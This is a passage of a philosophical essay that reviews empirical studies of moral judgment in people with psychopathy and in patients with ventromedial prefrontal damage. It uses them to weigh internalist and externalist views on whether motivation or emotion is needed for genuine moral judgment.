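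On Blair's theory, we would expect the opposite mistake. He thinks that most people find it unpleasant to see someone in distress, and that children learn from this to recoil from acts that cause distress. Someone without this reaction should regard the rule against hitting as an ordinary school rule that a teacher could suspend. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, describes a similar explanation, that people who don't empathize with a victim fail to see his suffering as a reason not to hurt him, whatever the authorities say. This would explain why some offenders treated hitting as something a teacher could permit, but it doesn't obviously explain why others thought talking in class would be wrong even with a teacher's permission.

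By Turiel's rule, the offenders with psychopathy made more moral judgments than the others. They might be able to make moral judgments without being able to tell them from conventional ones, like the girl who thinks that every broken rule makes somebody suffer. Their failure to mention victims is better evidence that something was missing, but it isn't conclusive, since a devout man who says that hitting is wrong because God forbids it doesn't mention the victim either.

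### Whether offenders answer strategically

Blair suggested that these offenders were trying to show that they had learned the rules. A patient who hopes for release may think it safest to condemn everything. He might then know that talking in class is less serious and a different kind of wrong, but the interview would not have revealed it.

The offenders without psychopathy presumably wanted to be released too, yet they drew the distinction. People with psychopathy may be more inclined to manipulate an interviewer, but a skilled manipulator who knew how ordinary people answer would have copied them. Saying that a boy may never turn his back on a teacher, even with the teacher's permission, sounds odd rather than virtuous. So the strategic explanation is most plausible if the offenders with psychopathy either didn't know what a normal answer was or expected the interviewer to reward severity.

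Blair also studied children at school, who, unlike patients, are not trying to get out of a hospital. According to Dolan and Fullam's summary of his 1997 study, children with psychopathic tendencies judged misdeeds much as other children did under the ordinary rules, but they distinguished moral from conventional misdeeds less clearly when asked to imagine that the teacher allowed them. They mentioned victims about as often as the other children. In a larger study in 2001, Blair and his colleagues found that children with these tendencies mentioned victims less often than other children when they imagined that the teacher allowed the act.

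A child may draw a weaker distinction between moral and conventional wrongs either because he thinks permission excuses hitting or because he thinks it doesn't excuse talking. Only the first explanation fits Blair's theory. The stories also make some answers hard to interpret, because a boy who says that anyone may smash the school piano if the teacher allows it may be thinking that a school can do as it likes with its own property.

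Dolan and Fullam gave the task to 115 boys in secure care or young offenders' institutions in the north-west of England, and kept their answers from the staff. They grouped the boys by low, moderate and high psychopathy scores. Under the ordinary rules, the groups distinguished moral from conventional misdeeds equally well. The high scorers tended to rate both kinds as more permissible than the low scorers did, so they don't seem to have been trying to make a good impression. When the teacher allowed the acts, the high scorers distinguished the two kinds less clearly than the moderate group did. If psychopathy caused this difference, one would expect the high scorers to differ at least as much from the low scorers, but Dolan and Fullam don't report such a difference.

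According to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, young offenders with psychopathic traits show a broad range of abnormalities in moral reasoning, but adults with such traits don't show the same range. Possible explanations given in the article are that their reasoning matures or that they get better at presenting themselves in a favourable light. Strategic answering could therefore hide a deficit in adults as easily as it could make them appear to have one.

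Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, changed the task to make strategic answering harder. They told participants that half of the listed acts were morally wrong and half broke only a convention, and asked them to sort the acts accordingly. Calling every act morally wrong would misclassify half of them, so a participant who wanted to make a good impression had to draw the distinction as well as he could.

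The participants were 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some groups of traits within the checklist did. The three researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to infer that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong, though they did not go so far as to say that they do know.

The later study counts heavily against the view that Blair had found a general inability. Blair's sample was very small, while the later one was over five times larger, and the later study removed the most obvious reason for participants to exaggerate. The link with IQ also suggests that the task partly measures general reasoning, as Royzman, Landy and Goodwin found with people who had no diagnosis.

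In the new format, however, an offender can do well by sorting the acts as he thinks other people would, just as the anthropologist could sort the islanders' taboos. The study therefore shows that many men with psychopathy know which wrongs other people consider moral and which they consider conventional, but it doesn't show whether the men themselves think that any of the acts in the moral group are wrong.

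### Dilemmas, accidents and threats

Other researchers have used stories that have no well-known answer for participants to copy. In the most famous, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In another version, someone must push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path to save the five. Most people are more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man. Psychologists call an answer "utilitarian" if it accepts one death to prevent several.

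Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record, all in the Netherlands. They used a checklist score of 26 as the threshold for psychopathy. In a separate test, a stressful task raised levels of the hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not significantly in the offenders with psychopathy, which suggests that these men were unusually unemotional. Yet all three groups accepted harm at a distance more often than harm that required physical contact, and the groups didn't differ reliably in how often they accepted either.

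The paper's title claims more than this result supports. The men were asked "Would you X?", which is about what they would do, not whether it would be right. Fourteen people are also too few to rule out a moderate difference. On four dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, the offenders with psychopathy said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the comparison groups, but the answers varied so much that the difference could have been due to chance.

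Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that someone may choose to push the man because he cares more about the five people or because he cares less about killing one. The second explanation is much more plausible for people with psychopathy. Pushing is also an action, so he may just be readier than others to act. Gawronski and Ng therefore favour giving people four versions of each dilemma. Acting does more good than harm in two versions and more harm than good in the other two. In each pair, a moral norm forbids the act in one version and requires it in the other. Comparing answers across the four versions lets researchers estimate separately how much consequences, norms and a general reluctance to act influence each person.

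Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, asked directly about moral permissibility. In one of their 48 stories, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. In the accidental version, the container is labeled "sugar" but holds poison, and the friend dies. In the attempted version, the container is labeled "toxic" but holds sugar, and the friend is fine. Twenty prisoners with psychopathy and 25 without it rated four kinds of acts from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable). The two groups' average ratings were as follows.

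| Kind of act | With psychopathy | Without psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm that occurs | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Attempted harm that fails | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accidental harm | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| Neutral act | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The two groups differed reliably only in how they judged accidents, which prisoners with psychopathy judged more leniently. Young and colleagues think that most people feel some urge to condemn Grace because her friend is dead, and that prisoners with psychopathy feel it less because the victim's suffering affects them less. The evidence for the difference is fairly weak. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and the correlation between psychopathy and leniency was .22 across all 64 prisoners tested, including those with intermediate scores.

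If the difference is real, it isn't a sign that these prisoners fail to make moral judgments. Grace had good reason to think the powder was sugar, and many moral philosophers would say she did nothing wrong. A man who excuses her because she meant no harm is giving a moral reason, whatever he feels about her friend. The prisoners with psychopathy also condemned the failed poisoning as strongly as the others did, though nobody was hurt, so they were evidently considering what Grace intended and not just reciting a rule against causing death.

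Emotion may make more difference when the harm itself is emotional. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) asked 40 students and local people how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone. People with more psychopathic traits were more accepting of threats such as "You better watch your back", with a correlation of .35. Their traits did not reliably predict how much weight they gave to harm on a general questionnaire. Because the two measures were so different, Cardinale and Marsh then wrote dilemmas in which the same act caused fear, physical harm, both or neither. People with more psychopathic traits again judged causing fear more leniently, but their judgments about physical harm differed little from other people's.

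They recall a sex offender who said in prison that he knew his victims were frightened, but that he had been frightened himself and "it wasn't unpleasant". If he really believed this, he misunderstood the harm he had done to them. His moral judgment might still work normally on the facts as he saw them, since most people see little wrong in giving someone an experience that isn't unpleasant. A person's moral judgments can therefore be abnormal because he misjudges the harm, even if he has a concept of wrongness.

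### How small the differences are

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Psychopathy had a correlation of .14 with unusual answers on tests of moral judgment, which means it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was .16 for dilemmas like the trolley problem and .10 for tests based on Kohlberg's theory, though the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The average correlation was .18 in published studies and only .03 in unpublished ones, so .14 may be too high.

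Most of the participants were students or other members of the public who filled in questionnaires about themselves. Marshall and colleagues found no sign that results differed for offenders, although they had too few studies to be confident of this. They left out studies of the moral/conventional task, so the analysis doesn't settle the dispute between Blair and Aharoni.

The dilemma studies measure which moral answers people give. Marshall and colleagues counted utilitarian answers in these studies as the unusual ones, so a committed utilitarian who would push the man off the footbridge would raise the score for moral deficits, even though nobody doubts that she is making a moral judgment. A correlation of .14 therefore doesn't mean that people with psychopathy have 2% less moral judgment.

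Tests based on Kohlberg's theory come closer to measuring whether a judgment is moral. In one of them, people read about a man whose wife will die unless he steals a drug, and then rank the considerations that matter most to the decision. Someone who puts the risk of prison first may be making a prudential judgment. People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly more weight to personal interest (a correlation of .11) and less to general principles such as human rights (−.22). Both effects are still small, and the first is based on only two studies.

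Total psychopathy scores may hide larger, opposing effects of individual traits. Marshall and colleagues describe an unpublished 2007 study in which offenders who were more impulsive, grandiose or antisocial appealed less often to advanced moral reasons, while those who were more callous and had shallower emotions appealed to them more often. The study included only 29 offenders, so the result may not replicate, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if a lack of feeling impaired moral reasoning.

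### Their own view or society's

Someone who merely knows what others condemn could give normal answers on most of these tests, so Hare's inverted-commas reading applies to offenders as well as to the imaginary Patrick.

Because "Is it OK?" is ambiguous, researchers can ask two questions instead. Gawronski and Ng review research in which participants say whether they find an act acceptable themselves and, separately, whether society would. Asking both questions distinguishes people who don't know what society condemns from people who know and disagree. It also makes Hare's suggestion testable, since someone who uses "acceptable" only to report society's opinion should give the same answer to both. But most decent people will also give the same answer twice about poisoning a friend, because they agree with society, so we learn little unless the answers differ.

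There is some indirect evidence that offenders with psychopathy are not simply repeating society's opinion. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 male offenders how strongly they supported five kinds of moral concern. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave weaker support to fairness and to preventing harm. They almost certainly knew that society disapproves of cruelty and cheating, so they were probably giving their own views. The results on accidents are weaker evidence, because people rarely discuss how to judge someone who unknowingly poisons a friend, and a man trying to report common opinion might have guessed wrong.

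However, an offender who says that harm matters little may be expressing a view about what morality requires, or admitting that he doesn't care what it requires. Only the first is a moral judgment, and a questionnaire about support for moral concerns doesn't distinguish the two.

Some researchers have therefore separated what people judge acceptable from what they would choose. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave ten moral dilemmas to 102 French students. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the only way to save them is to divert the fumes to a room where one patient is asleep. The students answered both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one patient, but no more likely to say it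 was acceptable.

The effect on choice was only just significant, and 91 of the students were women with no diagnosis, so the result may not apply to male prisoners. But *Rational, emotional, or both*, a 2021 study of criminal offenders, also separated judging from choosing. The offenders' total psychopathy scores had no meaningful relation to their moral decisions, although particular groups of traits did. Glenn and her colleagues suggest that judgment and choice might differ because people who are choosing think about what the choice would show about them, and people vary in how much being generous or honest matters to their self-image.

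Tassy and colleagues hoped that the distinction would explain why earlier studies disagreed. They wrote that Cima and colleagues found normal answers because they had asked participants for a judgment. But Cima and colleagues report asking "Would you X?", so on this theory they should have found a difference. The wording of questions may well matter, but it doesn't explain why these two studies got different results.

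If a man with psychopathy says that diverting the fumes is unacceptable but that he would do it anyway, his answers are what both an externalist and a follower of Hare would predict. This gap between judgment and choice makes offenders more like Patrick, so it can't settle what Patrick's words mean.

### Why the same results support different conclusions

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine hold that people with psychopathy don't make genuine moral judgments, relying partly on Blair's findings. Neil Levy wrote in 2008, in a passage that Marshall and colleagues quote, that psychopaths lack the "relevant moral knowledge" for moral responsibility. The forced-choice study made both positions harder to defend. In 2014 Levy argued that even people with psychopathy who understand what morality requires would not deserve full blame. His conclusion no longer depended on their failing a test, but it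 concerns responsibility rather than whether they make moral judgments.

Kumar takes the middle position that people with psychopathy make proto moral judgments but have an impaired capacity to make full ones. The small, scattered differences found in the studies fit this view, but so would almost any other mixture of results.

Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed the evidence in their 2013 chapter "Do psychopaths make moral judgments?" and found mixed results and no profound deficit. On this reading, people with psychopathy judge much as others do but behave abnormally. In a more recent essay, *Are Psychopaths Responsible*, however, Sinnott-Armstrong calls psychopathy a "disorder of moral appreciation", which suggests that a person can know that an act is wrong without grasping what its wrongness amounts to.

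The disagreement persists because these writers don't start with the same view of what moral judgment is. Consider three claims:

1. Nobody can make moral judgments without feeling some concern for others.
2. Some people with psychopathy feel no concern for others.
3. Those people make moral judgments.

These claims can't all be true. Someone already convinced of the first will accept the second, reject the third, and treat an offender's normal answers as imitation. Cima and colleagues treat the normal answers as real moral judgments and reject the idea that emotion has to come before moral judgment. Larsen likewise describes an interpretation on which the studies seem to falsify theories that explain psychopathy by an emotional impairment of moral judgment. Another set of normal answers can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether normal answers are enough to show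 moral judgment.

Abnormal answers would be inconclusive too. As PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, summarizes the debate, Nichols and Jesse Prinz argue that psychopathy supports theories that base moral judgment on emotion. Heidi Maibom and Kennett reply that people with psychopathy also have defects of reason, which might equally explain why they judge badly. If a man lacks sympathy and also reasons poorly about his own ends, his failure on a moral test doesn't show whether moral judgment requires sympathy or that kind of reasoning.

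Given these results, it is no longer reasonable to claim that people with psychopathy in general cannot tell which acts others regard as moral wrongs. Their answers about Grace also make it doubtful that they only recite rules. But nearly all these studies compare averages, while the philosophical dispute is about a person who doesn't care at all. A man can score 30 points on the checklist and still feel some remorse, in which case his moral judgments would not count against the first claim. To test that claim, researchers would have to find individuals who show no concern for anyone, if there are any, and question them at length about why they call an act wrong.

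## Motivation and emotion as further conditions

If researchers found a man who cared about nobody but could argue about right and wrong as well as anyone, they would have to decide whether his indifference mattered. Internalists think it does, but they disagree about how much motivation a moral judgment requires and whether that motivation must be the judge's own.

### Three versions of internalism

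Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, distinguish three versions. On each of them, nobody can judge that she is morally required to do something unless a further condition holds:

1. Generic internalism: she is motivated to do it, at least to some extent.
2. Conditional internalism: she is motivated to do it, at least to some extent, if she is also practically rational or, on another version, psychologically normal.
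3. Communal internalism: she belongs to a society in which moral judgments generally come with motivation.

Strandberg and Björklund treat these as claims about what moral words mean. Michael Smith holds the conditional version that requires rationality. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard are among those who have appealed to psychological normality.

A depressed woman says that she ought to visit her father in hospital, but she feels no inclination to go. A generic internalist has to say either that she doesn't really think she ought to go, or that she has some faint inclination she hasn't noticed. Michael Cholbi gives some support to the second answer by arguing from studies of depression that depressed people don't typically lose their moral motivation. Conditional internalists can accept that she makes the judgment, because depression interferes with rationality or normal functioning. Communal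 internalists can too, since the people around her are generally moved by their moral judgments.

Weakness of will is less of a problem for the three versions. A man might think he ought to tell his wife about his debts but put it off every evening. If the thought bothers him at all, he has some motivation to tell her, and none of the versions requires that motivation to be strong enough to make him act.

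Generic internalism implies that a lifelong amoralist, like the one Brink described, makes no moral judgments. Conditional internalists will disagree about him. If the condition is psychological normality, a man who has never cared about anyone presumably fails it, so his indifference doesn't prevent him from making moral judgments. If the condition is practical rationality, he may well meet it, since he may pursue his own interests efficiently, in which case he makes no moral judgments. Communal internalism allows that he makes moral judgments as long as he lives among people who care. It excludes only whole societies like Lenman's planet Amorality.

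These differences matter to anyone who tests moral judgment by collecting answers. If generic internalism is true, the tester must also find out whether the subject has any inclination to act on those answers. If conditional internalism is true, a tester who finds no such inclination can't conclude anything until she knows whether the subject is rational or normal. If communal internalism is true, the subject's own motivation is irrelevant. Everyone who grew up among ordinary people meets the communal condition, so testing them for it wouldn't help show which of them make moral judgments.

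### Roskies's argument from brain damage

Adina Roskies thought that real people could refute internalism. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she discussed patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low down in the middle of the front of the brain. Her argument has four steps:

1. These patients have normal moral beliefs and make moral judgments.
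2. They are not inclined to act on them.
3. So moral beliefs do not necessarily motivate, and any substantial form of internalism is false.
4. Internalists can weaken their claim until the patients no longer refute it, but then it is too weak to be philosophically interesting.

*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) summarizes the case of EVR, the best-known modern patient. He had been prudent and responsible until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. Afterwards he lost work because he was unreliable and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business. His long marriage ended, and after a short relationship with a disreputable partner he moved in with his parents. Yet he did at least as well as other people on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence and attention. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and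 motivation* adds that such patients can score high on Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning.

In 1990 Antonio Damasio and his colleagues showed emotionally evocative pictures to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and measured their skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes a person sweat slightly. The patients responded less than healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Later experimenters used a card game in which two of the four decks lose money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat before choosing from a bad deck and learned to avoid it, but patients with the same kind of damage did neither.

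These findings fall well short of establishing step 2, because most of EVR's troubles were failures of prudence. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, points out that EVR needed two hours to get ready for work, and on some days did nothing but shave and wash his hair. She concludes that internalism should concern what people think they ought to do all things considered, rather than their moral judgments in particular. This doesn't obviously save internalism, because if EVR thought that, all things considered, he ought to leave for work, and had no inclination to leave, he would be a counterexample to Jasser's version too.

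Sweaty palms aren't a measure of motivation either, because a patient looking at pictures in a laboratory isn't deciding anything. The evidence about what patients feel is mixed. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients in a 1996 study described sharp decreases in negative emotions, but those in a 2011 study had normal feelings when experimenters induced various moods, and were generally more negative in disposition than other people. Two studies of regret also had conflicting results, perhaps because some patients in one of them had damage that extended into a neighbouring area.

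In *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017), Stephanie Leary argues that the evidence doesn't show that the patients are entirely unmotivated. Roskies needs to show this, because generic internalism requires only some motivation. Leary's argument seems right. EVR may have felt slightly reluctant to let people down but been more strongly drawn to something else at the moment. Leary also suggests that the patients' judgments about what they ought to do motivate them less because the judgments are weaker. This is harder to assess. Researchers would need to measure the strength of a judgment apart from its effect on motivation, for example by how confidently patients hold it or how readily they give it up. Otherwise, calling the judgments weaker only restates that they motivate the patients less.

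There is some doubt about step 1 too. Schneider and Koenigs include moral judgment among the abilities this damage impairs. In 2007 Koenigs and others found that patients were more willing than other people to approve of acts like pushing the man off the footbridge, though an unusual verdict can still be a moral judgment. Researchers also disagree about whether the patients distinguish moral from conventional rules. Jasser lists insensitivity to the distinction among their symptoms, while Roskies thinks they can draw it.

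### Whether the patients have moral beliefs

Most of Roskies's critics have denied that the patients hold the moral views they state. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), Roskies lists three replies that Kennett and Fine make in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*: that the patients lack moral concepts, that they use moral words in inverted commas, and that they are in fact motivated. Kennett and Fine also distinguish a verdict about someone in a story from the judgment "I ought to do this now", the kind internalists think must motivate. The distinction fits the patients, whom Jasser describes as having difficulty turning abstract claims about other people into practical knowledge about themselves. A patient could say that the husband in Kohlberg's story should steal the drug, yet never think that he himself ought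 to keep a promise he is breaking.

To answer this, researchers would have to question patients while they make a choice. If a patient on his way out says, "Yes, I promised to stay in, and I ought to", and then leaves without a qualm, we can no longer say that he was judging only when he wasn't facing the choice himself.

Cholbi accepts that the patients understand moral concepts, reason normally, lack the motivation and don't use moral words in inverted commas, but he denies that this gives them moral beliefs. Someone can reason that if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong too, without believing that enslaving people is wrong. Roskies answers that someone with only such conditional beliefs could not say whether selling people is wrong, whereas the patients answer such questions much as other people do. Cholbi could say that the patients merely suppose that slavery is wrong,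 but he would then have to explain how brain damage turned a lifetime of beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

Cholbi also argues that what the patients do outweighs what they say, because a person believes something only if she behaves as people who believe it characteristically do. Roskies replies that "characteristically" can be read in two ways. If it means that people who believe an act is right are always motivated to do it, Cholbi has assumed internalism. If it means that they are usually motivated, there can be exceptions, and the patients may be among them.

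Cholbi could avoid assuming internalism by appealing to a general view of belief. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), Eric Schwitzgebel defends the view that intellectual endorsement isn't enough for belief on any subject. A man who says that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid, but who is habitually rude to cleaners, doesn't fully believe it. On this view, EVR wouldn't fully believe that he ought to keep his promises, for a reason that isn't specific to morality. But Schwitzgebel recommends the view on the practical ground that it directs attention to what matters most about belief. Someone more interested in whether EVR has an opinion about promises than in whether he can be relied on could reasonably prefer the view that intellectual endorsement is enough.

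Cholbi's last argument is that the patients are bad at telling what other people believe, and therefore can't be trusted about their own beliefs. The evidence favors Roskies here. The patients pass the standard tests of understanding that another person has a false belief. They do badly at recognizing a faux pas, which requires working out how a remark will make somebody feel. Difficulty in reading feelings doesn't show that a patient is wrong about whether he thinks slavery is immoral.

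In Roskies's account, the damaged area connects moral thinking to the brain's systems for emotion and motivation. Damage breaks this connection but leaves moral beliefs intact, much as some people with amnesia can't form new memories but keep their old ones. In healthy people, moral beliefs motivate because of how the brain is wired, and it could have been wired differently.

Roskies argues convincingly that the patients have moral beliefs, but less convincingly that the beliefs don't move them at all. Even if she is right on both points, conditional internalists can reply that people with brain damage are not psychologically normal. Roskies thinks this makes their view uninteresting. The disagreement is about how strong a connection between moral judgment and motivation internalism has to claim. *Internalism and modal strength*, a commentary on work by Jesse Prinz, observes that such disputes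 aren't about the evidence, since Roskies accepts that brain areas involved in moral judgment normally send output to areas involved in emotion.

If a "normal" person is one free of depression, brain damage and the like, conditional internalism implies that a healthy woman who says she ought to give to famine relief, but has no inclination at all to give, doesn't really think she ought to. The view would be trivial if "normal" meant "moved by one's moral judgments".

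### What ordinary people say about an unmoved judge

Both sides have usually claimed that ordinary people would agree with them about such a woman. In 2002 Nichols asked 26 students about John, a criminal with psychopathy who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Of these students, 85% said that John really understands that hurting others is wrong.

Strandberg and Björklund asked 176 people, almost all of them students, about Anna, who watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. When asked whether Anna could still think she is morally required to give, 76% said yes. The figure was 79% when the story described Anna as mentally healthy, 79% when she was deeply depressed and 60% when she was apathetic. Conditional internalists should expect people to say no about the healthy Anna and yes about the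 depressed one, but participants gave the same answer about both. In a follow-up study, 81% thought that people in a society could regard certain acts as morally required even if none of them was ever motivated to do any of those acts.

Participants were less generous when Anna was a psychopath. Only 42% said she could think she was required to give.

Strandberg and Björklund then ran new studies with three other researchers, and the results were much less favourable to externalism. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (2014), Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues repeated Nichols's study word for word with 93 people, and only 48% said John really understands. They also wrote a new story to rule out even weak motivation. Anna is in a shop, choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the one on the left, $20 will go to starving children. She thinks not taking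 it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she tells the cashier she doesn't care which one she gets.

The researchers varied the explanation of Anna's indifference and asked different groups whether she understands, or believes, that it is wrong not to choose the left phone. In a comparison version, Anna feels some motivation. She prefers a black phone, but a white one helps the children, and she takes the black one after an inner struggle.

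| Anna's state of mind | Said she understands | Said she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Struggles, then feels some guilt | 85% | 80% |
| Unmoved because a personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% |
| Unmoved because she lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| Unmoved, with no explanation | 55% | 36% |
| Unmoved, and calls acts wrong only because others do | 51% | 45% |

Björnsson and colleagues think most people probably have an internalist conception of moral belief, and that conditional internalism fits the pattern best. People seem to expect a moral belief to motivate, and they make allowances when something like a crisis explains why it doesn't. Participants also said Anna had the belief about as often when she was only following other people's usage as when she lacked empathy. The researchers therefore suspect that many apparently externalist answers weren't about Anna's own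 moral opinions.

Another of their results counts against this suspicion. They asked some participants whether Anna "herself thinks" the choice is wrong, which better separates her opinion from her neighbours'. Only 20% said yes when she was following other people's usage, but 49% did when she merely lacked empathy. So about half the participants apparently thought Anna had a moral opinion of her own even though she was unmoved.

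The two sets of studies may not conflict as much as they seem to. Strandberg and Björklund asked what was possible, while Björnsson and colleagues asked what was actually the case. Someone can consistently think that a person could believe she ought to give without being moved to, and still doubt that this Anna believes it. An externalist would expect this combination, because he can treat a lack of motivation as evidence that the belief is missing. The phone story may have encouraged such doubts by putting "morally wrong" in quotation marks and describing Anna as classifying acts, as if she were only labeling them.

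Participants may also have meant different things by "believe". *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* argues that everyday psychology has two categories of belief, thick and thin, and that this ambiguity has misled internalists and externalists. If so, both groups of participants could be right about Anna.

Surveys are relevant to arguments that rely on what everyone would say, though they can't show whether EVR had moral beliefs. Even when the story gave no reason for Anna's indifference, 36% of participants said that she believed the choice was wrong. If motivation were part of the plain meaning of "she believes it is wrong", it would be surprising for so many competent speakers to miss the contradiction. But externalists can't claim that everyone agrees with them either, and a philosopher who wants to reform the concept of moral judgment can set the surveys aside.

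### Three claims about emotion

Strandberg and Björklund noticed that the unusual result about psychopathy came from participants who had never studied philosophy. Of these, 58 said that Anna couldn't think she was required to give, and 31 said that she could. Most of these participants accepted that a depressed Anna who was equally unmoved could make that judgment, so a lack of motivation can't have been what bothered them. Strandberg and Björklund guess that it was her inability to empathize. Ordinary people may therefore associate moral judgment more closely with feeling than with motivation.

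That association could take several forms. Emotions might cause moral judgments or be part of them, or a person might need emotions to acquire the capacity to make moral judgments.

There is good evidence that emotions sometimes cause moral judgments or make them harsher. Besides Nichols's study of disgusting table manners, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust at a certain word, and those people then judged acts more severely when the description contained it. But this doesn't show that emotion is necessary for moral judgment, since an effect can also occur without one of its causes.

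Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016), in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, propose a model that gives emotion a larger role. For example, an observer sees Mr Blue, who is on a swing, hit Mr Red. Her distress at Mr Red's injury leads her to think badly of Mr Blue. If she realizes that it was an accident, she has to suppress this first reaction. If Mr Blue tries to hit Mr Red and misses, there is no injury to upset her, so her emotion comes from imagining what Mr Blue wanted to do.

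On this model, someone who reacts only weakly to others' distress would be lenient about accidents, and probably about failed attempts too. But the prisoners with psychopathy who judged Grace were lenient only about the accident. This is some evidence that a person can condemn a bad intention without much feeling, unless the prisoners felt more than their diagnosis suggests.

Prinz makes the stronger claim that emotions are part of moral judgments. On his view, to think that stealing is wrong is to have a sentiment against it, meaning a disposition to feel guilty if one steals and angry at others who do. Someone can therefore think that stealing is wrong without feeling anything at that moment. If Prinz is right, something like internalism follows, because guilt and anger normally move people to act.

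Brain scans can't establish this view. If areas involved in emotion are active while someone judges that stealing is wrong, the emotion may be part of the judgment, a cause of it, or a result of it. A better test would be to find someone who has lost the disposition and see whether her judgments lack anything besides the feeling. Prinz can also explain why people disagree about cases like Anna's. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, offers a rival explanation, that philosophers who find amoralists impossible are thinking of the emotional reactions that typically accompany moral judgments, not the judgments themselves.

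### Losing the emotions after learning to judge

According to Blair and Nichols, feelings about suffering lead children to see hitting as more than a broken rule. Their theories are about how people acquire the capacity for moral judgment, and don't imply that an adult must feel something every time she judges. Similarly, a child may need a parent to hold the saddle while learning to ride a bicycle, but can later ride without that help.

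Patients with brain damage provide some evidence that people need emotion to acquire moral concepts. In 1999 Steven Anderson and his colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were sixteen months old. Unlike EVR, they reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do, largely in terms of avoiding punishment. Roskies concludes that people need the ventromedial area to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. Two cases are very few, and children with such damage may have trouble learning from any reward or punishment, so a lack of moral feeling might not be what held these two back. But the contrast with EVR, who had his surgery at 35, is what one would expect if emotion mattered mainly for learning.

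A nurse who once felt strongly about cruelty might lose those feelings after a stroke. Prinz would have to say that she no longer thinks cruelty is wrong, at least if she has lost the disposition to have the feelings and doesn't just fail to have them on some occasions. Perhaps she only remembers having disapproved of it, as a painter who has gone blind remembers which of his pictures were red.

Whether that is plausible depends on what she can still do. Suppose she learns that a restraint she used to approve of causes patients lasting pain, and she says she was wrong to approve of it. She can't be reporting her old feelings, because those favoured the restraint. She is applying what she understands about cruelty to a new fact and reaching a conclusion of her own. Her former colleagues reach the same conclusion for the same reason, but they also wince. It would be very odd to say that they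 are making a moral judgment and she isn't.

She may still judge less well, or less often, than she used to. Feelings draw people's attention to wrongs that their principles don't mention, so she might overlook a new kind of humiliation that would have upset her before. Roskies accepts a limitation of this kind when she says that the patients have difficulty acquiring new moral knowledge.

Present emotion probably isn't necessary for moral judgment, but past emotion may be. If it is, a lifelong absence of feeling would be a much stronger reason than a recent loss of feeling to doubt that a person's competent answers express moral judgments. A tester would need to know the subject's emotional history, and couldn't learn it from the answers alone.

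### Adding motivation or emotion to competent answers

Even if neither motivation nor emotion is necessary for moral judgment, there is still the question of whether either is sufficient when combined with competent answers. Motivation clearly is not. A salesman may apply his company's code of ethics to difficult cases, call breaches "wrong" and follow the code strictly, only because his bonus depends on it. An internalist will say that the motivation has to come from the moral judgment itself. But then a tester has to establish that the salesman is making a moral judgment before she can tell whether he has the right kind of motivation.

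Emotion has a similar problem. A child who dreads punishment may give all the right answers about hitting and feel awful at the thought of it. Guilt seems more specifically moral than dread, but people can feel guilty about things they don't think are wrong. For example, a woman who grew up in a strict church that forbade dancing might have left the church and see nothing wrong with dancing, yet feel guilty whenever she dances and so avoid it. To keep the peace when she visits her parents, she might tell them that dancing is wrong, and she might be able to defend the rule as well as their minister can. She would then have the competent answers, the guilt and the motivation without believing that dancing is wrong.

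## Grasp of reasons and personal endorsement as further conditions

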